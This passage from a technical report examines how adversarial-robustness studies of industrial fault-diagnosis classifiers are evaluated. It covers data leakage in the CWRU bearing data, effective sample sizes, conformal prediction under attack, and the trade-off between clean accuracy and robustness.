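### What leakage does to the figure under attack

Most of the attack studies on bearings used the CWRU data, where leakage is nearly unavoidable because each combination of fault type and size exists in only one bearing at each end of the motor. If all of Chen and Yan's data came from one end, the label "0.014 inch pit in the outer race" applied to only one bearing, and no split could have put a different bearing with that label in the test set.

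The healthy signals have the same problem. Rosa, Braga and Silva (2024), in *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset*, point out that the data contain only one healthy configuration, so any split of it leaks information between the training and test sets. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by using recordings in which only one end of the motor had a damaged bearing. They trained on healthy signals from one end and tested on healthy signals from the other.

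Leakage can also help the simulated intruder. Habibollahi Najaf Abadi trained the surrogate on 40% of the CWRU dataset, which the study also used for the plant's classifiers. The intruder therefore almost certainly had recordings of the bearings he was attacking.

A leaked test understates the misclassification rate under attack if the classifier does worse on new bearings. Suppose a network labels 99% of leaked windows correctly and an attack reduces that to 60%. If it labels only 60% of windows from new bearings correctly before any attack, its error rate on them is already 40%, the same as on the leaked windows under attack.

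The effect on the attack success rate is harder to predict. Training pushes the network towards high confidence on the windows it sees, so near-copies of them may need larger changes before their labels flip. But a network that recognises bearings by faint quirks may be easy to fool, because a small change can hide a quirk. Adversarial training could also protect only inputs close to memorised windows, and a leaked test would then exaggerate its benefit.

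Nobody seems to have published an attack study with a bearing-wise split. Vieira and colleagues have released their code, so somebody could run PGD twice at the same budget on one of their fixed networks, once on windows from the training bearings and once on windows from new bearings.

### Ten thousand windows from ten bearings

Suppose a classifier withstands an attack on all 10,000 test windows. Its true failure rate may still be above zero. If the windows are independent, a classifier with failure rate p passes all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the p for which that probability is 5%:

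p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 10,000 windows the bound is about 0.03%. But if the windows come from 10 bearings, and the attack works on either every window from a bearing or none of them, then n is 10 and the bound is 25.9%. The same test is therefore consistent with an attack that works on a quarter of all bearings.

Most real tests fall between these extremes. With N windows in total, m from each bearing, and a correlation ρ between the errors on two windows from the same bearing, the effective sample size is

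N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

For 10,000 windows from 10 bearings and a measured misclassification rate of 40%, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | ±1 point |
| 0.01 | 910 | ±3 points |
| 0.1 | 99 | ±10 points |
| 1 | 10 | ±30 points |

Even a correlation of 0.01 reduces the effective sample size by 91%. The Ottawa tests used up to 240 windows from 24 recordings of eight bearings. Vieira and colleagues noticed that windows from the same recording had such similar scores that the curves of detections against false alarms rose in steps.

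An evaluator can estimate the uncertainty in the misclassification rate without knowing ρ by resampling whole bearings or machines. If the test set has 10 bearings, a program draws 10 of them at random, allowing repeats, pools their windows and calculates the rate. It does this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval.

Suppose the attack fools the classifier on every window from two of the bearings and on 10% of the windows from the other eight. With 1,000 windows per bearing, the overall rate is 28%. Resampling windows gives an interval of about 27% to 29%, whereas resampling bearings gives 10% to 55%. To compare two classifiers, the program should draw the same bearings for both in each resample and record the difference in their rates, because some bearings are harder for any classifier.

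Resampling is unreliable with very few bearings, and it fails when the classifier made no errors, because every resample then gives an error rate of zero. In that case the evaluator has to use the formula for the upper bound, with the number of bearings as n.

### Simulations, test rigs and working plants

No single source of data is good for every purpose:

| | Simulated process | Test rig | Working plant |
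| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent cases | Thousands of runs | Often a few dozen bearings | Many healthy machines, few faults |
| True state | Known | Known | Often uncertain until a mechanic opens the machine |
| Best use | Rare faults, and attacks that play out over time | Real vibration and physical tampering | False alarms and ordinary disturbances |
| Main weakness | Simplified noise and faults | Artificial damage on one machine | Nobody can safely sabotage it |

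Simulation solves the shortage of independent cases. The Tennessee Eastman data that Pozdnyakov and colleagues used contain 2,800 runs. Moving a 32-step window forward one step at a time would yield about 5.5 million windows from these runs, but neighbouring windows would share 31 of their 32 steps. Dividing the windows at random would put near-copies in both the training and test sets, so the evaluator has to divide the data by run. Pozdnyakov and colleagues don't say how they divided theirs. Even with 20 test runs per fault and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate for any one fault would be 14%.

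Researchers also choose which faults to include. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) follows common practice in leaving out Tennessee Eastman faults 3, 9 and 15, because they cause no observable change in the mean or variance of the data. An intruder needs no attack to hide such a fault. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of windows from the 18 remaining states and 10% of windows from these three. With equal numbers of windows from each state, a study that leaves out the three faults would report a misclassification rate of 5%, and one that includes them would report 17%.

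Rig data come from real machines, but researchers often make the damage with a tool. The Paderborn data's creators found that classifiers trained on artificial damage did poorly on bearings that had worn out naturally. In the same kind of test, Knap and colleagues got a macro-F1 of at most 0.64 when classifying three states, although switching to a different healthy bearing may also have lowered the score. An attack tuned to a machined pit may work differently on a worn race.

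A test can also be hard for reasons that don't matter to a plant. In another of their tests, Knap and colleagues trained on signals sampled 12,000 times a second and tested on signals sampled 48,000 times a second. They didn't convert either set, so a 3,000 Hz vibration had four readings per cycle in training and 16 in testing. The best score was 0.363, but a plant could avoid much of this problem by resampling the signal.

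Working plants rarely record which bearing was in which machine. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting the data by sensor instead of by bearing, but a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings. Keeping groups of nearby sensors on the same side of the split is safer, or whole machines if the classifier will run on machines it has never seen. Evaluators can run the attacks on stored copies of the recordings without putting the plant at risk.

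### Rare faults and the choice of windows to attack

In Chen and Yan's test, 90% of the windows were faulty, but in a plant, one window in 1,000 may be. Suppose an attack makes a classifier mislabel 60% of faulty windows and 10% of normal ones. The misclassification rate under attack is then 55% on test data like Chen and Yan's but about 10% in the plant. Separate rates for faulty and normal windows are the same in both cases.

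AUROC doesn't depend on the mix either, but it can stay the same under an attack that hides every fault. It measures only how the scores rank the windows, whereas a plant raises an alarm when a score passes a fixed threshold. An attack that lowered every window's fault score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged, but could push every faulty window below the threshold. The evaluator therefore has to fix the threshold on clean data and keep it during the attack.

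Perales Gómez and colleagues altered only anomalous samples, which suits an intruder who wants to hide faults. But a real intruder may not know when the fault begins and would probably alter every window. A test should therefore alter every window too, with each change meant to make the classifier output "normal". The tester can then count how many faulty windows the attack hides and check whether altering the normal windows raises false alarms that could expose the intruder.

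Results should be reported by time since the start of the fault, so that the earliest windows can be assessed separately. Tennessee Eastman faults develop gradually, so the first windows labelled faulty may still look normal. These windows count as successful attacks even if the classifier would have misclassified them without the attack.

### Altering the signal or its features

Some attacks alter the features but not the signal they came from. If a window has an average strength of 2, a peak of 6 and a peak-to-average ratio of 3, an attack that adds 0.1 to each feature produces 2.1, 6.1 and 3.1. But 6.1 divided by 2.1 is about 2.9, so no signal could have these features. The monitor in the ventilator study used these three features, as do many other monitors.

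Attacks on images made from a signal may also exaggerate what an intruder at the sensor could do. Some studies turn 1,024 readings into a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values. Most small changes to such an image do not correspond to any vibration. An attack on the image would be realistic only if the intruder had broken into the computer that makes the images.

Overlapping windows cause a similar error even when the attack alters raw readings. If windows overlap by half, most readings appear in two of them, and an attack that treats each window separately may raise a reading in one and lower it in the other, although a real intruder can send only one value for each reading. The evaluator should alter the whole recording first, then cut it into windows and use the plant's own software to calculate the features.

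Attacking through that software is harder. A peak, for instance, depends on a single reading, so its gradient with respect to every other reading is zero. The evaluator should therefore add an attack that relies only on queries, not gradients.

### Data for tuning a defence

Engineers often try many settings of a defence and keep the best. If they use the test data to choose it, luck will inflate the result. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy under attack of 70%, and chance moves each measured accuracy by about 5 points. If these errors are independent, the best measured accuracy will be 79% on average.

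Pozdnyakov and colleagues chose the size of their networks on a separate validation set, but they don't say which data they used to choose the defence settings. Knap and colleagues tuned each model on training data only. But for each scenario they list whichever of the four conventional models scored best on the test data, so even their low scores are slightly inflated. Vieira and colleagues used different splits for tuning and testing, but they acknowledge that the same bearings appear in both.

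The test needs separate groups of bearings for training the classifier (including any adversarial training), choosing the settings and running the final attack. The means and ranges used for scaling should come from the training group alone. A black-box test needs a fourth group to train the surrogate model. The CWRU data can't supply four groups from one end of the motor, because it has only three bearings there with each type of fault in the sizes most studies use.

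### Prediction sets and the assumption an attack breaks

An uncertain classifier can also return several labels, such as "normal or ball fault". Mei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Prediction Set in Fault Detection with Risk Guarantees via Significance Tests*, use a method that guarantees how often such a set contains the true state. They set aside N calibration windows whose states are known and give each a score s, equal to 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to the true state. For a new window x, they calculate the same score S(x, y) for every possible label y, and then

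p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores above S(x, y)) / (N + 1)

The set contains every label for which p(y) is greater than a chosen risk α. With 99 calibration windows and α = 0.1, a label is in the set if at least 10 calibration scores are higher than its own. The set contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the network is.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration windows and the new window are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, so the new window does not differ systematically from the others.

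Mei and colleagues trained five networks on the CWRU data and tested them on bearing data from Southeast University, then did the reverse. Accuracy was between 24% and 36%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four states. The prediction sets still contained the true state at the target rate, but at α = 0.1 they held between 3.0 and 3.8 of the four labels on average, so a planner could do very little with them.

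The calibration windows came from the same dataset as the test windows, and apparently from the same recordings. The guarantee therefore covers more windows from those bearings but doesn't extend to a new bearing. With one calibration window from each of 10 bearings, the p-value p(y) can't fall below 1/11, or about 9%, so at α = 0.05 every prediction set would contain all four labels.

Mei and colleagues also claim that the false alarm rate stays below α, but their procedure doesn't guarantee this. It reports a fault whenever the set contains any fault label, even if "normal" is in it too. A set with three of the four labels always contains a fault label, so a healthy machine would trigger an alarm most of the time. The claim would hold if the monitor raised an alarm only when "normal" was missing from the set and the calibration used only normal windows.

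An attack breaks exchangeability, because the intruder alters the new window but not the calibration windows. If he lowers the probability of the true state from 0.9 to 0.001, its score rises from 0.1 to 0.999. Hardly any calibration score will be higher, so the true state drops out of the set. Mei and colleagues tested no attacks, but under a strong one the share of sets that contain the true state could fall to zero.

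Calibrating on attacked windows would restore the guarantee only if the intruder used the same attack. A certificate, meaning a proof that no change within ε raises any score by more than Δ, could extend the guarantee to every attack within ε. The monitor would subtract Δ from each score of the new window before comparing it with the calibration scores. The attack then couldn't lower p(y) for the true state below its value on the unaltered window, but the sets would become larger.

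## How to read the gap between clean and attacked performance

Once the evaluator has chosen an attack, a budget and test data, the test gives two accuracies for the same windows, one without the attack and one with it. Many readers look first at the gap between them:

gap = clean accuracy − accuracy under attack

The undefended MLP from the Tennessee Eastman benchmark labelled 88.7% of clean windows correctly and 46% under FGSM at ε = 0.30 standard deviations, a gap of about 43 points. A small gap can indicate robustness, but a useless classifier can have one too. If a program labels every window "normal", its gap is zero because no attack can change its answer.

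| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLP without a defence | 88.7% | 46% | 43 points | 48% |
| MLP after adversarial training | about 77% | 74% | about 3 points | about 4% |
| One label for every window | about 5% | about 5% | 0 | 0% |

The last row assumes 21 equally common states. The program in that row has the smallest gap and the lowest attack success rate. A gap can also shrink because clean accuracy falls. Adversarial training narrowed the MLP's gap by about 40 points, but 12 of those came from lower clean accuracy. Readers therefore need clean and attacked accuracy from both before and after the defence.

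Some definitions have the same weakness. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) defines adversarial accuracy as the share of samples whose predicted label stays the same under every change within the budget, even if that label is wrong. A program that gives every sample the same label would therefore score 100%. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) counts a sample only if the classifier labels it correctly under every allowed change, so the same program would get no credit for samples it mislabels.

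### Converting one rate into another

If an attack never corrects a wrong label, it can only take away labels that were right. The two accuracies are then linked:

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

The attack success rate is therefore the gap divided by the clean accuracy. For the undefended MLP this is 42.7 / 88.7, or 48%, while the misclassification rate under attack is 54%.

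Attacks do sometimes correct labels. When Pozdnyakov and colleagues combined quantisation with adversarial training, the MLP's accuracy under FGSM rose from 82% at ε = 0.03 to 84% at ε = 0.12, so the larger attack left some windows right that the smaller one had made wrong. If an attack corrects a share r of the initially wrong windows, the formula becomes

accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate) + (1 − clean accuracy) × r

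If r were 10%, the attack success rate for the undefended MLP would be 49% instead of 48%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by counting a window as wrong if the classifier mislabels it either with or without the attack, since an intruder can always leave a window unchanged.

Comparing one study's attack success rate with another's misclassification rate can be misleading. Under a one-variable attack with shifts of up to 10%, the network tested by Zhuo and colleagues had a misclassification rate of 52%, almost the same as the MLP's 54%. But they report an attack success rate of 36.5%, which makes their network look much harder to fool when compared with the MLP's 54%. The MLP's attack success rate would have been 48%. The two studies also used different attacks and budgets, so neither the misclassification rates nor the attack success rates show which network is more robust.

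Switching between accuracy and a macro-averaged F1 score can also change the size of the gap. Suppose a test set has 900 normal windows and 100 faulty ones, and the classifier labels all of them correctly until an attack hides 80 of the faults. Accuracy falls by 8 points, to 92%. The F1 score is 0.96 for the normal state but only 0.33 for the faulty one, so the macro-averaged score falls from 1 to 0.65.

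Accuracy and macro-averaged F1 can differ even when the states are equally common. If there are four such states and an attack makes a classifier label every window "normal", accuracy is 25% and macro-averaged F1 is 0.10. Converting one into the other requires the confusion matrix. Kim and colleagues reported accuracy for their attack on bearing classifiers and Lee and colleagues reported F1 for theirs, so the falls in the two studies aren't comparable, even though the two groups share members.

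Relative changes also cause confusion. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a study of image classifiers, lists one accuracy gain under the Carlini–Wagner attack as 4.60%. That is the relative change; accuracy rose from 49.37% to 51.64%, or 2.27 percentage points.

### Why a defence can cost clean accuracy

Adversarial training with PGD at budgets up to 0.3 lowered the clean accuracy of the benchmark's TCN from 90% to 77%. Pozdnyakov and colleagues explain that the many altered examples make it harder for the network to learn the patterns that help diagnose faults.

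A fault may shift hundreds of readings slightly, and an ordinary network detects it by adding up these small shifts. If the attack is allowed to move every reading by more than the fault does, the shifts in the altered windows indicate the wrong class, and a network trained on those windows learns not to use them. It then also misses them in clean windows, where they indicate the correct class.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on how the engineer trains the classifier. Training the TCN with FGSM at the single budget of 0.1 left its clean accuracy at 90% but gave it no protection at other budgets. Training with FGSM over the whole range of budgets reduced clean accuracy to 78%, as did training with PGD at 0.1 alone.

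Quantisation loses information more directly, through rounding. The TCN stayed at 90% with 256 levels, but fell to 86% with 64, 82% with 32 and 76% with four.

### When a defence pays for itself

A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the classifier worse whenever nobody is attacking. It's worth having only if attacks are frequent or costly enough. Let q be the share of windows that an intruder alters, c the clean accuracy lost through the defence, and b the accuracy gained under attack. If all errors cost the same, the defence breaks even when

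(1 − q) · c = q · b, so q = c / (c + b)

For the MLP with adversarial training, c is 88.7 − 77, or 11.7 points, and b is 74 − 46, or 28 points. The break-even share is 11.7 / 39.7, or about 29%. If the intruder alters a smaller share of windows than that, the undefended network makes fewer errors overall.

The 77% is an estimate, because Pozdnyakov and colleagues report the clean accuracy of defended networks only for the TCN. The adversarially trained MLP scored 77% under random noise at every budget, so its clean accuracy is probably close to that. On the TCN, accuracy under the weakest noise matched clean accuracy for adversarial training and for quantisation, but was 2 points lower for the autoencoder and 3 points lower for the combined defence. If the MLP's clean accuracy were 80%, the break-even share would fall to 24%.

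The share also changes with the attack. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack at ε = 0.30, the undefended MLP had 24% accuracy and the defended one 71%, which gives a share of 20%. Under FGSM at ε = 0.015, the defence improves accuracy less, and the share is 41%.

An error under attack may cost more than an ordinary one, since an intruder can choose the fault to hide. If it costs k times as much, the break-even share becomes c / (c + k · b). For the MLP under FGSM at ε = 0.30:

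| Cost of an error under attack, relative to a clean error | Break-even share | Equivalent time per year with every window under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29% | 108 days |
| 10 | 4% | 15 days |
| 100 | 0.4% | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 0.04% | 4 hours |

At the invented paper mill, an intruder who attacks one of the 60 motors for one month a year alters about 0.14% of the windows. With the benchmark's accuracies, adversarial training would be worthwhile only if an error under attack did about 300 times as much harm as an error on clean data. That ratio is hard to reach if some of the errors that the defence adds on clean data are also missed faults, because a missed bearing fault does the same damage with or without an intruder. The published accuracies don't show how many of the added errors are missed faults.

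For the TCN, the published clean figures allow a comparison of four defences. The attacked accuracy below is the lowest under any of the benchmark's six attacks at ε = 0.30:

| Defence of the TCN | Clean accuracy | Lowest accuracy under attack | Break-even share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90% | 19% | – |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 77% | 72% | 20% |
| Autoencoder | 77% | 53% | 28% |
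| Quantisation, 32 levels | 82% | 29% | 44% |
| Quantisation and adversarial training with FGSM | 89% | 42% | 4% |

The combined defence in the last row becomes worthwhile at the smallest share of altered windows, because it lowers clean accuracy by only about 1 point, which is no more than the uncertainty stated for the undefended network. Adversarial training with PGD becomes the better choice once the intruder alters more than about 29% of the windows, or about 4% if errors under attack count ten times as much as errors on clean data. An attack adapted to the rounding might lower the combined defence's accuracy under attack below 42%.

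Some studies merge clean and attacked accuracy into a single score, which hides this choice. Wang and colleagues use both the mean, which is the expected accuracy if half of all inputs are attacked, and the harmonic mean, which penalises a low value more heavily. On a 100-class image dataset, the method MMA had 60.6% clean accuracy and 18.4% under AutoAttack, while SOVR had 52.1% and 24.3%. MMA has the higher mean (39.5 against 38.2), but SOVR has the higher harmonic mean (33.1 against 28.2). If all errors are equally serious, MMA is better as long as fewer than 59% of inputs are attacked, and few plants would expect more than that.

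### The dispute over whether the cost is avoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Its example can be adapted to a machine that is equally likely to be normal or faulty. One sensor gives +1 for faulty and −1 for normal, and is right 95% of the time. Another 1,600 readings each shift by only 0.075 standard deviations, up for a faulty machine and down for a normal one. Averaging them reduces the noise to 0.025 standard deviations, a third of the shift, so the average alone gives the right state more than 99% of the time.

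An attacker with a budget of 0.15 can shift every faint reading far enough that a faulty machine's faint readings look exactly like a normal machine's. The strong sensor's reading keeps its sign. In 95 of 100 attacked windows, the strong sensor indicates the true state and the faint readings indicate the opposite one. Each of these windows looks just like a clean window from the opposite state in which the strong sensor is wrong.

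The strong sensor and the faint readings disagree in only 5 of every 100 clean windows, and in those the faint readings are right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can mislabel at most one of the five, so it must follow the faint readings in at least four. Under attack it follows them at the same rate, but they are now wrong. It is therefore right in at most a fifth of the 95 windows where the strong sensor is right, which is 19% of all windows. A classifier that uses only the strong sensor has 95% accuracy with or without the attack.

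More data or a larger network wouldn't help, because the limit follows from the data themselves. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) describes this as a result about linear classifiers, but the proof covers every classifier.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar loss of clean accuracy in experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%. With the attack's perturbation limit cut to a quarter, clean accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. At the larger limit, using clean examples for half of the training restored about 5 points of clean accuracy but lowered accuracy under attack by about 4 points. With very little training data, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on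 handwritten digits.

Yang and colleagues replied that real images don't resemble the example. They measured how far each image is from the nearest image of a different class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. On CIFAR-10, the smallest such distance between training images was 0.212, compared with an attack budget ε of 0.031. If all classes lie at least 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is always right, even under attack. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" and blame the training methods. Their adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of its clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images. On a set of house-number photographs, dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% on clean images and from 54.2% to 57.9% under attack. An ordinary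 network with dropout was still more accurate on the clean photographs, at 96.7%.

Their distance test would prove little about sensor windows. Suppose each of the 1,664 readings in a Tennessee Eastman window contains independent noise of 0.3 standard deviations. Two windows from the same state would then typically differ by about 1.4 in at least one reading, well above 2ε = 0.6. Normal windows and windows with a fault that leaves no visible trace would therefore pass the test for separation, although no classifier could tell them apart. The nearest-class classifier also has limited practical use because it requires knowing every input that each class can produce.

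*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that a classifier that is both accurate and robust can exist, and an accurate one can be easy to learn, but learning one that is both takes much more data.

Morris and colleagues studied problems with two states and classifiers that can draw any boundary between them. They compared the boundary of the most robust classifier with that of the most accurate one. The distance between these boundaries is at most proportional to the attack budget ε if the accurate boundary is smooth, and to √ε if it has corners. A small budget therefore moves the boundary only slightly. This is compatible with the example of Tsipras and colleagues, since the bound barely limits the distance once ε is as large as the differences between the states.

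For finite data, the number of samples the theorem's guarantee requires grows at least as fast as (1/ε) to the power 1.5d, where d is the number of input values. With d = 1,664 and ε = 0.1, that is about 10²⁴⁹⁶ samples. Real sensor data are far more regular than this calculation assumes, so a network may need far fewer, but the theorem gives a plant no practical assurance.

Researchers disagree about whether robustness must reduce clean accuracy. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) calls the trade-off fundamental and cites exact limits for linear models. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) lists several attempts to reduce it, including adding unlabelled data and weighting misclassified examples differently. Wang and colleagues found that weakening the attack on training images near the boundary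 between classes improved clean accuracy and hardly affected robustness, which suggests that part of the usual loss of clean accuracy is avoidable. On CIFAR-10, with a PreActResNet-18 network, their method reached 82.8% clean accuracy and 51.7% under AutoAttack. The most robust of the 11 earlier methods they compared on that network reached 82.3% and 50.8%, so progress is slow.

Sensor data offer only indirect evidence on whether small networks cause the loss in accuracy. In the Tennessee Eastman benchmark, adversarial training and the autoencoder left all three networks with 75% to 77% accuracy under the weakest random noise, although the MLP has about 23 times as many weights as the TCN. If small networks caused the loss, the MLP should have lost less. About one window in eight may contain only faint evidence of its state, for example at the start of a gradual fault, and both defences may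 discard this evidence. Accuracies for each fault, by time since it began, would test this explanation. The loss could also come from the defence settings, which Pozdnyakov and colleagues tuned only on the TCN.

Zhuo and colleagues report the opposite result for the same chemical process, with adversarial training improving their classifiers' prediction accuracy. They had only about 500 samples of each fault and defended against changes to a single variable. Their gain would fit the finding that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce.

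### CyberProtect without its clean figures

If the 20% and 82% in the abstract by Specht and colleagues are both rates for attacked inputs, the gain on attacked inputs (b) is 62 points, but the loss of clean accuracy (c) is unknown. If retraining lowered clean accuracy by 5 points, the gain would equal the loss when about 7% of inputs are under attack. If it lowered clean accuracy by 13 points, as for the TCN, that share would be 17%.

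The later chapter by Specht and Otto reports that the original network labelled 82% of clean inputs correctly, and that the retrained network labelled 80% correctly under attack. If the attack never turned a wrong label into a right one, the retrained network must have labelled at least 80% of clean inputs correctly. Retraining would then have lowered clean accuracy by at most 2 points and broken even with about 3% of inputs attacked, which would be an excellent result.

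But that condition may not hold. FGSM uses the correct label to choose the direction of each shift, so the altered inputs contain information about that label, and a network trained on them can learn to use it. The network might then do better on attacked inputs than on clean ones, and its clean accuracy could be well below 80%. Specht and Otto could find out with one test of the retrained network on unaltered production cycles not used in training.
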